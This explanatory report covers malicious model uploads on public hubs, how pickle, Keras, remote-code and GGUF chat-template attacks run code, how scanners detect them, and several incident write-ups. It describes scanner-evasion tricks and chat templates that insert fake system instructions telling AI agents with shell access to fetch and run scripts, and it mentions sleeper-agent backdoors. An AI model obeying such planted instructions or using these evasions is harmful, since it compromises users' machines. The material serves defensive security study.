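# Malicious and Tampered Models on Public Model Hubs, and Who Detects Them

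## Model hubs, harmful uploads and the claim that many eyes will catch them

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload a trained machine-learning model and anyone else can download it. Hubs copy the design of software registries such as NPM and PyPI, which programmers use to share JavaScript and Python code. Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of money and computing time, so many people start from a model someone else has trained. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers who work this way for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), and three gave a shortage of computing power as the reason.

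Hugging Face runs by far the largest model hub. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe the hub as the main global platform since 2019 for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. The hub has grown very fast. Jiang and colleagues reported over 60,000 models, and Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, reported 752,269 in July 2024. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 while scanning all of them for malware.

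Other hubs are much smaller. Zhao and colleagues counted 5,932 models on the data-science site Kaggle and 5,749 on the Chinese hub ModelScope as of July 2024. Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, has its own library. Mintlify's *obtaining models* lists that library and ModelScope as alternative sources of model files.

### From a model's name to a running model

A repository is one model's folder on a hub. It holds the weights, a settings file that describes the model's architecture, a description page called a model card, usually a licence, and sometimes program code. Hugging Face tracks each folder with Git, the version-control system programmers use for source code. The owner can therefore change any file later, and each change leaves a dated record called a commit.

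Every repository's name combines the publisher's account and the model's name, as in distilbert/distilgpt2. A programmer passes that name to a loading function, which fetches the files and builds the model in memory. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* also gives a one-line download command and instructions for copying the whole folder with Git. People who don't program can click "Use this model", which runs the model in a desktop application if they have it installed, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*.

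Nobody has to open a file in this process. One of the hub's own examples downloads a scikit-learn model and loads it directly with joblib, which Zhao and colleagues class among the formats that can run arbitrary code when loaded.

Users mostly check who published a model. The engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed commonly picked models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta because they believed those companies clean their training data carefully. In their analysis of attacks, Zhao and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that users trust well-known hubs and popular contributors and put convenience ahead of checking. The interviews are consistent with that assumption.

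### Three kinds of harmful upload

Some uploads contain files that run code. Certain file formats can carry instructions that the user's machine executes while loading the weights, and a repository can also include ordinary Python code that the user allows to run. The security firm Protect AI describes a model that contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it. Such a model may otherwise work normally. Chat templates, the small scripts that turn a conversation into the exact text a model reads, also fit best in this category. Düzgün found templates that added instructions the user never saw, while the weights did nothing unusual.

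Other uploads imitate a publisher. The simplest way is typosquatting, publishing under a name easily mistaken for a familiar one. Zhao and colleagues also describe how an attacker can register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned, or use a leaked access token to upload from an organisation's real account.

Other uploads have altered weights but no malicious code. Someone has changed these numbers after training so that the model misbehaves in a chosen way, for instance by answering one question falsely and all others correctly. Machine-learning researchers call a model a BadNet if it scores well on standard tests but badly on inputs that the attacker has picked.

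These methods combine easily:

- Code with weights: researchers built EvilModel, in which, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, the bytes of a malicious program sit inside the model's parameters until something extracts and reassembles them.
- Code with imitation: the security firm HiddenLayer built a malicious model file that let it pose as the hub's own file-conversion bot, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.
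- Imitation with altered weights: an attacker in that bot's position could replace other users' models, and so put altered weights under a publisher's real name.

Models openly advertised as having their safety training removed are a separate matter. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such stripping as a misuse risk, since it makes a model more useful to people who already intend harm. But a person who downloads badLlama gets what the name describes, so observers have no deception to expose. Models labeled this way can still be deceptive in other respects. Two of the malicious models that Düzgün found were advertised as uncensored but carried a hidden Windows trojan, which is why they count as malicious uploads here.

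### The many-eyes argument

The idea that open publication protects users comes from software. Its best-known form appears in Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay about Linux, the operating system that thousands of part-time contributors built over the internet. Raymond, a programmer, argued that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he says more carefully that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will pin down almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder, and Raymond accepted the correction.

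In a passage he added to the essay in 2000, Raymond explains why having more people helps with debugging. He reasons that a complicated bug can produce many symptoms, and that many paths can lead from a symptom back to the cause. Some paths are much easier to follow than others, and nobody can tell which in advance. One expert who tries them in turn may start with a hard one, but a hundred people who each try a different path will probably include one who gets an easy one. He also stresses that contributors select themselves. They care enough about a program to use it, learn how it works and attempt a repair, so what they send in tends to be worth reading.

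Raymond was writing about accidental bugs, but later writers extended his argument to security and then to AI. *Increased security through open source* (2008) adds that open code lets several independent teams judge a system, and cites evidence that fixes for open-source software come out almost twice as fast as fixes for closed software. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) extends the expectation to AI models, where outsiders could audit the weights, training data and documentation for safety problems that the developer missed. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes the same case on behalf of an industry alliance that includes Hugging Face, but grants that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

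Some people in software security doubt that the law holds even for code. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a record of a meeting on government software supply chains, reports one participant's view that no one is really reviewing open code. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) argues similarly that if anyone had been looking, they would already have found the flaws that language models now find wherever people point them. The post also acknowledges that the work is hard for humans and that a small number of people were finding and reporting vulnerabilities, so the evidence suggests that few people looked, rather than none.

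### What the argument needs on a model hub

Many eyes can protect a hub's users only if the material is open, someone able to recognise the problem has a reason to look and does so, and their report leads to the upload's removal.

Some uploads are easy for outsiders to inspect. Anyone can see the account name on an imitation's page. A file that runs code takes more effort to check, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows how to list the instructions inside a pickle, a common Python model format, without executing them. Weights are harder to check. Anyone can download them, but they are a long series of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that people need the training data and code as well as the weights to study a system. Nobel and colleagues make the narrower point that outsiders can test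 how an open-weight model behaves but have little means of tracing why it behaves that way.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post answering a code-security company, replies that every known method for detecting poisoned weights needs some kind of access to the model. Its main example is a set of probes that Anthropic used on its own "sleeper agent" models, which it had trained to misbehave on a trigger. The probes detected the misbehaviour almost perfectly. This is a fair point about what specialists can do with weights in hand, though Anthropic knew what it had planted, and a person browsing a hub does not. Access to the weights makes a specialist's test possible and gives a casual reader almost nothing.

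Raymond thought little of bug reports from people who cannot see the source code, because they describe surface symptoms and leave out the background that a developer needs. Almost everyone who chats with a model is similarly unable to inspect its weights. An expert can do better by comparing a suspect model with a trusted copy of the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the small structured edits it tested could remain visible in such a comparison. But harmless fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular use, can produce the same kind of signal, so a difference from the original is weak evidence of tampering. Fine-tuned models are also very common on the hub. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

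The analogy with software is probably weakest when it comes to users having a reason to look. A bug gets in the user's way, so the user has a selfish motive to track it down. An infostealer, a program that quietly collects passwords and keys, gives its victim no such motive if it works as intended, and neither does a model with one false fact among millions of true ones. Raymond's parallel search begins from a symptom, and the maker of a malicious upload tries not to leave one. Without a symptom, people look only out of suspicion or curiosity, or because their job involves it.

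Attention is also very uneven. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular took 49.6% of all downloads. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reported that in August 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% of repositories took 99.2% of the total. The two sources presumably count differently, because growth cannot explain the gap. The hub added about 530,000 repositories between January and August, and even if none of them had reached 200 downloads, the share below that level would have risen only from half to roughly 59%. On either count, a very large number of repositories have had hardly any visitors, and even a high download count can come from automated systems that fetch a model repeatedly without anyone looking at it.

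Finally, a report has to have an effect. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, the finder or a maintainer can write a fix, and everyone gets it in the next release. A malicious upload has to be removed, which only the owner or the hub can do, and removal does not protect anyone who has already run the file. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user reports a repository by opening a menu on its page, picking a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writing a description, which then appears as a public discussion. Malware is not a separate option. The discussion can warn other visitors before any moderator acts, but presumably it also warns the uploader. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes more generally that people who report problems and people who receive the reports do not always have the same incentives.

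### Who does the finding

The finder of an upload is whoever first identified it as malicious. Finders fall into six classes, which differ in how and why they look for malicious uploads.

- Ordinary users come to the hub for a model and have no job or project that involves hunting for bad ones.
- The hub's own scanners are programs that inspect uploads automatically. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that they check every file at each commit and that a warning appears if any file looks unsafe.
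- Firms whose scanners the hub runs are under an arrangement with Hugging Face, which shows their results on its pages. They include JFrog, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes, and Protect AI.
- Outside security firms, such as HiddenLayer in its demonstration with the conversion bot, examine the hub without running a scanner for it. They sell security products or services, and a striking discovery is good publicity.
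- Academics search for malicious uploads in order to study them. Zhao and colleagues belong here, although they worked with the financial company Ant Group.
- Lone researchers, such as Düzgün, search on their own initiative and publish under their own names.

In the strict sense, the community catches an upload only when an ordinary user recognises it as malicious before any scanner, firm or researcher does. The user does not have to name the malware, so a comment that a file tries to run a strange command would be enough. A complaint that the model does not work would not count, and neither would repeating a warning that the hub already displays. Announcements by people who uploaded a proof of concept themselves, to show that an attack is possible, are also excluded.

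The claim that many eyes will catch harmful uploads can also mean, more loosely, that openness lets outsiders check. Discoveries by academics, outside firms and lone researchers support this version, because they can examine uploads only when the files are public. These discoveries are poor evidence that ordinary users do the checking. But the public record probably undercounts what ordinary users find, because firms write blog posts about the malware they discover, while a user who simply deletes a suspicious file leaves no public record.

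## How an uploaded model can run code, and how scanners look for it

Malicious code in an uploaded model can be in the instructions that some formats store with the weights, or in other files in the repository, so someone who checks the wrong file will see nothing unusual. Copying the weights themselves into memory is harmless.

### Instructions inside pickle files

Pickle is a Python module for saving data, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses it by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a normal PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. Most of the archive is blocks of numbers, and one small file, data.pkl, contains the steps for putting them back together.

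Those steps form a program. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Python runs it on a simple virtual machine, the pickle machine. The machine follows the instructions in order and keeps its results on a stack, a pile where each new item goes on top. Most instructions build ordinary data such as numbers, text and lists, but a few import a function by name or call one. Pickle needs these because Python can rebuild some objects only by running a function. A programmer can give a class a method, `__reduce__`, that returns almost any function the programmer chooses, along with its arguments. Python writes both into the file when it saves the object, and calls the function when it loads the file.

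A pickle program that prints the word "hello" needs only five instructions, apart from a marker for the format version:

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports Python's print function and puts it on the stack | print |
| BINUNICODE "hello" | Puts the text on the stack | print, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments with one entry | print, ("hello",) |
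| REDUCE | Takes off both items, calls print with the argument, and puts the result on the stack | None |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | empty |

The word appears on the screen at the REDUCE step, while the file is still loading, so the user does not have to run the model or even look at it. Since print returns None, Python's empty value, the user gets nothing that resembles a model, and a victim would notice. An attacker can easily avoid this by adding code to an existing pickle. In an example from Hugging Face, a tool called Fickling inserts a print command into a pickle, and loading the result prints the message and returns the original data as usual.

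A pickle file can name functions that are already on the user's machine, but it can't carry a new one. According to Hugging Face's guide, an attacker can get around this by naming exec, a built-in function that runs any text as Python code, and supplying the code as a string. An attacker can also name a function that passes a command to the operating system.

Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011. Other formats, including joblib and dill, have the same problem because they build on pickle. NumPy's array files, which Zhao and colleagues class as safe, are safe only with the default settings. Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that such a file can also contain a pickle, which runs if the user has turned on the allow_pickle option.

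Pickle files are still common. Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained one in March 2025. Repositories that offered weights only as pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

### Functions stored in a layer

Keras, a library for building neural networks from layers, has a similar weakness. Most layers perform a fixed calculation, but a Lambda layer runs a Python function that the model's author wrote. When Keras saves such a model in its HDF5 format, it stores the function as bytecode, which is compiled Python. So an attacker can put a whole function in the file, which pickle does not allow.

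A person can't read bytecode, but a decompiler can turn it back into ordinary source code. Zhao and colleagues extracted the bytecode from the model's settings, added the header that Python normally puts on compiled files, and decompiled the result.

TensorFlow, the library underneath most Keras models, describes a model as a graph of operations, some of which read or write files. Zhao and colleagues flagged models that used these file operations but did not investigate further, reasoning that the operations cannot directly run system commands. That now looks too optimistic. Ali and Case tested their scanner on four attacks that other researchers had built entirely from legitimate TensorFlow functions, some of which ran code or opened a shell. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks of this kind when they wrote.

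### Python files in the repository

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains code for common model architectures. If a model uses an architecture the library doesn't include, the uploader adds a Python file that defines it to the repository. The auto_map entry in the settings file, config.json, matches the library's standard loading classes with classes in that Python file.

Transformers runs the file only if the user agrees, normally by adding trust_remote_code=True to the loading command. The library then downloads and imports the code, which runs with all the permissions of the user's program. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends extra caution with these models and suggests naming a specific commit, because otherwise the uploader can change the code after the user has read it. Many legitimate models need the option, so an instruction to switch it on is not suspicious in itself.

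In 2026 security firms found several ways past this safeguard. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes one that researchers at Pluto discovered. Transformers copied values from config.json into its internal settings without checking whether outsiders should be able to change those settings. One setting determined where the library got its code for attention, a central calculation in language models. An attacker could point it at another repository, and Transformers would fetch and run Python code from there even with trust_remote_code=False. The attack worked only if the user had installed the optional kernels package, which is common on machines with graphics processors. The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix.

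Zafran Security found related flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, so an attacker could try to give the two steps different inputs. In one variant, the attacker would change the settings file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Zafran noted that somebody would probably be downloading a popular repository at the right moment. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026.

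A config.json or a short Python file is much easier to read than a pickle. But to spot the problem in the Transformers case, a reader would have had to know that one obscure entry could cause a download, and presumably almost nobody outside Pluto knew this.

An uploader can also use the model card to tell users to download the repository and run a script, supposedly to install or start the model. Genuine projects often include such scripts. No loading option protects users in this case, because they run the script themselves. The script can be short and look harmless, since it can fetch the rest of the payload from another server.

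### Chat templates and hidden programs in GGUF files

GGUF packs everything needed to run a language model into one file. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found no known way to inject code into the format. That is still true in a narrow sense, but the uploads Düzgün described in November 2026 got around this limit by relying on someone else to run the code.

A GGUF file contains a header, a table of settings, a table giving the position of every tensor (a block of weights), and the weights, in that order. One of the settings is the chat template, a program in the Jinja2 language that the software running the model applies before every reply. The user never sees the template's output.

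Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so the template can't start malware on its own, but it can add text. Düzgün found templates that responded to a trigger phrase by inserting a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Other templates made the model begin each answer with a command for the user to copy. Both attacks succeed only if an agent or a person carries out the instruction. Models in other formats also come with chat templates, usually in a separate text file, so this part of the method is not limited to GGUF.

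The other part is specific to GGUF. The tensor table determines where the last block of weights ends, and the usual software ignores everything after that point, so an attacker can append a complete program there without changing how the model loads or answers. The program does nothing until something, such as the command that the model prints, reads it out of the file and starts it.

The upload is hard to recognise because the template contains only text and the program sits in a part of the file that is never loaded. In one of the files Düzgün examined, the attacker had also compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for.

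### What safetensors and weights_only prevent

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a file can't contain anything like the "hello" program. The loader also rejects any file that its declared tensors don't fill exactly, which prevents someone from hiding a program at the end. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support the format's reputation for safety.

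Safetensors covers only the weights file. A repository with safe weights can still contain custom Python code, a malicious script, a chat template with hidden instructions, or a config.json that exploits a bug in the library. The format also can't reveal whether someone has altered the weights, since a file with altered weights is still a valid safetensors file.

Uploaders who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place for people with older software, which creates another gap. According to Hugging Face's guide, Transformers loads the safetensors version when it finds one, so most users of that library never load the pickle file. The safetensors copy doesn't protect someone who loads the pickle file directly with PyTorch.

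PyTorch's own defence is an option called weights_only, which has been the default for its loading function, torch.load, since version 2.6. The option replaces the ordinary pickle machine with a restricted one that accepts only the functions and classes needed to rebuild plain tensors and a few basic types of data. The restricted machine cannot import anything new while loading. It would stop at the first line of the "hello" program, because rebuilding weights never requires print.

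According to PyTorch's documentation, a file loaded with this option can still crash the program or use up its memory, and memory corruption may still be possible. The option applies only to torch.load, so it doesn't protect against a malicious joblib file or Python script.

The bigger difficulty is that some harmless models fail to load. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki warned PyTorch users that files containing a whole model object, rather than just its weights, would now fail, and that files with NumPy arrays would need extra permissions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that the restricted machine does not allow. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a single month.

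A user who runs into this gets an error message that suggests either approving the specific function or switching the protection off. Switching it off is quicker, but PyTorch recommends doing so only for files from a trusted source. Some libraries have already switched it off for their users. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled the protection in their loading code because their own models would not load with it.

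### Four ways to scan a model

A scanner has to separate harmful function calls in a pickle from harmless ones, because ordinary PyTorch models also call functions to rebuild their tensors. The "hello" program is a useful test case because it uses the same instructions as real malware but does no damage.

#### Denylists

The simplest scanners extract the names of the functions a file imports, without running the file, and compare them with a list of dangerous ones. Picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, and Protect AI's ModelScan both work this way.

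Zhao and colleagues' list of unsafe built-in functions includes exec and eval but not print, so a scanner using it would pass the "hello" program. The scanner would flag a version that used exec, even if it only printed the same word.

A denylist typically fails when an attacker finds a dangerous function that isn't on the list. Python and its common add-on packages contain many functions that can end up running a command, and attackers can test their files on the public scanners before uploading them. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models to demonstrate the problem. One used functions missing from the lists of two leading scanners, and the other used listed functions but reached them indirectly.

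The scanner also has to find the instructions before it can check them. Ali and Case describe pickles inside layers of compression that scanners don't unpack, and malformed files that crash the scanner but still load on the victim's machine.

Denylists produce false alarms too, because most dangerous functions have innocent uses. The function getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, accounted for 91.2% of the risky function uses that Zhao and colleagues found in models and dataset scripts. They inspected these uses of getattr and found none that were malicious. Adding functions to the list catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

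#### Allowlists

An allowlist, such as the one used by PyTorch's weights_only option, names the functions a model may use and rejects everything else. It blocks even an obscure dangerous function that an attacker has found, because that function won't be on the list.

An allowlist typically errs by rejecting a harmless model, as it would with the "hello" program. Someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and a single list for all models will leave out things that some of them need. Hugging Face's pickle guide suggested letting people write their own lists, in a file like the one that tells Git which files to ignore.

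PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to automate the choice of which classes and functions a model may use. It analyses the source code of each machine-learning library and lists the ones that library's models could need. It then enforces that list while a model loads. In their test, it refused about a fifth of the harmless models. An attacker might still be able to build something harmful from permitted functions, though this is much harder.

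#### Tracing data from source to use

MalHug, Zhao and colleagues' scanner, analyzes what the code in a model file does with data. It first recovers the code. For a PyTorch file, it unpacks data.pkl, lists the instructions, and searches for any that import functions or create objects. If it finds any, it uses Fickling to translate the pickle into something close to normal Python and extracts any code hidden in the arguments. For a Keras file, it decompiles the Lambda layers.

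Next, MalHug traces how data moves through the recovered code. Its rules pair a source, where sensitive data enters, with a sink, where that data could do harm. Reading the user's environment variables, which often include passwords, is a source, and sending a web request is a sink. Either may be harmless alone, but code that sends those variables in a web request is probably stealing them. This lets MalHug ignore many harmless calls that would set off a denylist. It presumably wouldn't flag the "hello" program, which prints a fixed word to the screen.

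The method misses flows that its rules don't describe and code that it fails to recover. It also doesn't suit some attacks. A shell command, for example, is just text until something runs it, so Zhao and colleagues added a separate search for known suspicious patterns. Tracing also can't determine why someone wrote the code. Some files that MalHug flagged were researchers' experiments, which the team had to separate from real attacks by hand.

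#### Running the model and recording its system calls

Ali and Case built ModelShield on the principle that malware must eventually act, however well its author has hidden the code. ModelShield loads and runs the model in a separate process and records its system calls, which are the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program.

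Monitoring system calls is difficult because loading a harmless model can also produce thousands of them. ModelShield wraps the library's loading function to label the thread, or strand of execution, that loads the model. A monitor inside the Linux kernel attaches this label to every system call the thread makes. Any process the model starts inherits the label, so the scanner can separate what the model caused from other activity.

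Some payloads run only when someone uses the model, so ModelShield also feeds it made-up input, such as a random image for a vision model. It compares the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. The pattern for stealing a login key, for instance, matches only if the process reads a key file, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection. For some patterns, the scanner also checks whether the amount of data sent roughly equals the amount read.

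This method fails when the payload does not act during the test. ModelShield runs on Linux, so a command meant for Windows does nothing. The payload may need a package that the test machine lacks, or it may wait for a certain phrase or date. The scan is also slower, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model compared with 2.3 for ModelScan. Ali and Case still consider that fast enough to screen a whole hub.

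ModelShield would detect that the "hello" program writes to the screen and would pass it. That result is enough for a user who wants to know whether a file does damage, but not for one who wants to know whether it can run code at all. The collection of malicious files that Kellas and colleagues assembled includes several that only print something, so by its standard passing them is a miss. They were the largest group of files that ModelShield passed.

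All four methods look for code that runs on the user's machine, so they are poorly suited to detecting a chat template that only adds text. Ali and Case do not list GGUF among the formats for ModelShield, and running such a model would probably reveal little, because the harmful command runs only after someone copies it. Düzgün wrote a separate tool, gguf-radar, that inspects the template and looks for extra bytes after the last tensor. It can also rebuild a clean copy of the file without changing the weights.

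### The checks on Hugging Face

Hugging Face added its security checks over several years. Its current security documentation lists its own malware and pickle scans, along with scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. That list has no page for VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects reports on malicious files, but Hugging Face announced in 2025 that it would also display VirusTotal results.

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, does the malware scan. Hugging Face was already using it in about 2022, when the company's pickle guide still called safetensors an experiment. The guide warned that ClamAV did not detect pickle attacks. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, announced in August 2025 that an update had added detection for dangerous code in common model files such as .pt and .pkl.
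- The pickle scan dates from the same early period. Whenever someone uploads a pickle, it extracts the imported functions and shows them next to the file, with suspicious ones highlighted. Hugging Face maintains the underlying lists on a "best-effort" basis and tells users that the method is not foolproof.
- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, joined in October 2024. It examines files in public repositories for attacks that use pickle, Keras and other formats. Hugging Face notes that Guardian also benefits from reports by bounty hunters, outsiders whom Protect AI rewards for finding flaws.
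- JFrog's scanner followed in March 2025, as DevOpsDigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025) records. When it finds code in a model, it analyses what the code does, because Hugging Face had observed that such code is not always malicious.
- VirusTotal came last, in October 2025.

In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero (2025) write that every public repository is being continuously scanned, but the process they describe is less thorough than that suggests. Hugging Face computes a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks up whether VirusTotal has already analysed a file with the same hash. It does not send the file itself. This catches copies of known malware, but changing a single byte changes the hash, so a payload made for one upload will normally have no record.

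Scanners can miss malicious code in ordinary Python scripts. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists the file types that the firm's scanner examines, which include pickle, Keras and GGUF files but not ordinary Python scripts. ClamAV checks every file, including scripts, but it mainly looks for known malware, so it may miss a new script that downloads its payload from elsewhere.

#### What a user sees

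A repository's file list shows a badge beside each scanned file, and visitors can open the reports from the different scanners. VirusTotal (2025) gives an example in which its result appears alongside the others and links to a full public report. Hugging Face explains that if a file has no badge, the scan may be waiting or still running, which can take a few minutes, or it may have failed, so a missing badge does not mean that the file is safe.

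Scanners also disagree with each other, so users have to decide which result to believe. JFrog cautions that some models Hugging Face labels "Dangerous" aren't malicious, and that some malicious models don't have the label.

Hugging Face's documentation describes these scans as a way to warn users, and mentions no automatic block on downloading a flagged file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an older account, says that the company usually flags a problem without removing the model, and that users download at their own risk. The malware page advises the repository's owner to delete the suspicious file. This makes sense if an honest owner uploaded an infected file by accident, but not if the owner is the attacker. Hugging Face can also step in itself, and it disabled access to one malicious model after Ali and Case reported it.

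A warning on a web page also reaches only people who visit the page. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the hub's labels as a little tag for users who are browsing. A programmer who copies a model's name into a loading command may never see the tag, and an automated system won't.

Users who do see a warning may struggle to interpret it. Kellas and colleagues give the example of ner-english-fast, a flair model that finds names in English text and has had over a million downloads. The hub's pickle scan highlighted several of its imports as suspicious. The researchers reviewed the model's pickle instructions by hand, read the flair library's source code to check that those instructions belonged there, and found that the model was harmless. Hugging Face invites users to email the company if they think an import is unsafe, but a user would need to do much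 the same work to know whether to write.

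## Incident reports: model files that run code

Most of the malicious model files that researchers have described in detail open a reverse shell, a payload that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and runs the commands the attacker sends. Security firms found most of these files by scanning Hugging Face with their own tools. Several uploaders seem to have been testing a technique rather than trying to steal anything, so it is hard to say how many cases were real attacks.

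### JFrog's 2024 sweep and the goober2 model

By early 2024 JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. It did so as an outsider, since the hub did not add JFrog's scanner to its own pages until a year later. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about half could hijack objects on a user's device and about a fifth opened a reverse shell. PyTorch files made up 95% of the total and Keras files the rest.

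JFrog says that the 100 or so models contain "real, harmful payloads" and that the count excludes false positives. It also says that most "malicious" payloads on the hub are attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One of its examples only opens the calculator on a Mac. The two descriptions seem to conflict, but both can be true if JFrog was judging what the code does and not why someone wrote it. In that case, the figure of 100 is not a count of attacks. JFrog gives no number for uploads whose authors meant to harm users. Some press coverage made the figure sound firmer than it was. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024), dated 28 February, has "at least 100" where JFrog wrote "around 100".

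The model that JFrog examined most closely was goober2, a PyTorch file from a new account called baller423. The file used pickle's `__reduce__` method to make Python run a short program during loading. On Linux or macOS, the program connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at the other end a command line on the user's machine. On Windows, it did the same with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. The attacker could then do almost anything the user could.

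JFrog published the code, which is fairly crude. On Windows it retries until it reaches the attacker's server, then waits for the command line to close, so the loading command would appear to hang. On Linux or macOS the connection runs in the background, so the model can go on loading. But the code also redirects the whole program's output to the attacker, so a user working in a terminal would stop seeing any. If the server were down, Python would normally print an error naming the function connect_and_spawn_shell. Raymond's bug hunters start from a symptom, and this payload could easily have produced one. Users did report a later model from a possibly related account, star23, and Hugging Face blocked it.

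JFrog mentions no user report of goober2 itself. The firm's scanner flagged the file, and its researchers then extracted the payload with Fickling. JFrog does not say when baller423 uploaded the model, so readers cannot tell from the firm's write-up how long the file was available. The repository was gone by the time JFrog published, and the firm does not say whether Hugging Face or the uploader deleted it.

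It is also unclear how the hub's scanners classified the file. Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, says the model evaded the hub's malware scanner by using `__reduce__`. JFrog does not say this about goober2. The explanation is doubtful because the hub's pickle scan already looked for such calls, but it could still be true of ClamAV, which did not detect pickle attacks until 2025.

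The same article gives the account's name as "baller432" in its own text and "baller423" in a passage it quotes from JFrog. JFrog uses "baller423" throughout, so "baller432" is almost certainly a typo.

The address in the payload belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes, so JFrog thought researchers might be involved. To find out what the uploader wanted, the firm set up a honeypot, an isolated machine with fake passwords and software a data scientist would have, and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection broke off after a day, and no commands had arrived.

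This is fairly weak evidence of innocence. An attacker could have broken into a machine on a research network and used it as a relay, and could have recognised the honeypot or lost interest. JFrog thinks researchers may have been responsible but criticises them anyway, because security researchers are not supposed to publish a working exploit that connects to a real address. Loading goober2 would have given a stranger control of the user's machine, even if that stranger was a researcher.

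### Two broken files that the hub's scanner passed

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two repositories with reverse shells that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. One was glockr1/ballr7, and the other was a repository from the account who-r-u0000 whose name was a long row of zeros. Both payloads checked the operating system and then connected to a fixed address, as goober2's did. ReversingLabs lists only one address for the two, so the same person or group was probably behind both. The name "ballr7" also seems to refer to the earlier baller models, though ReversingLabs doesn't make that connection.

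The uploader had packed the files in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, so PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. The instructions in each archive's pickle also became invalid shortly after the payload.

To test the effect of a break like this, ReversingLabs first made a valid pickle that creates a text file on the user's machine. Picklescan, which the hub uses, warned about it, as expected. The researchers then made a second version with one extra byte just before the instruction that ends the program. That byte is an instruction that should be followed by text, but no valid text came after it. Picklescan stopped there with an error and didn't report the dangerous function. Python also failed there when the researchers loaded the file, but only after creating the text file.

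Picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it never got to the second step when the file was damaged. Python, by contrast, carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it runs any code that comes before the damage. The "hello" program would still print the word if its ending were damaged, because it does so one instruction before the end.

The experiment shows that a broken pickle could get past Picklescan, but not that the break is why Picklescan missed these two files. ReversingLabs also thinks the 7z compression is the likely reason, and it did not test the two explanations against each other.

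ReversingLabs found the files with its own commercial scanner, Spectra Assure. Three of the scanner's rules matched because the pickle data could run code, start new processes and open network connections. The firm accepts that legitimate models sometimes do these things too, so, as in JFrog's case, researchers had to examine the flagged files and judge whether they were malicious.

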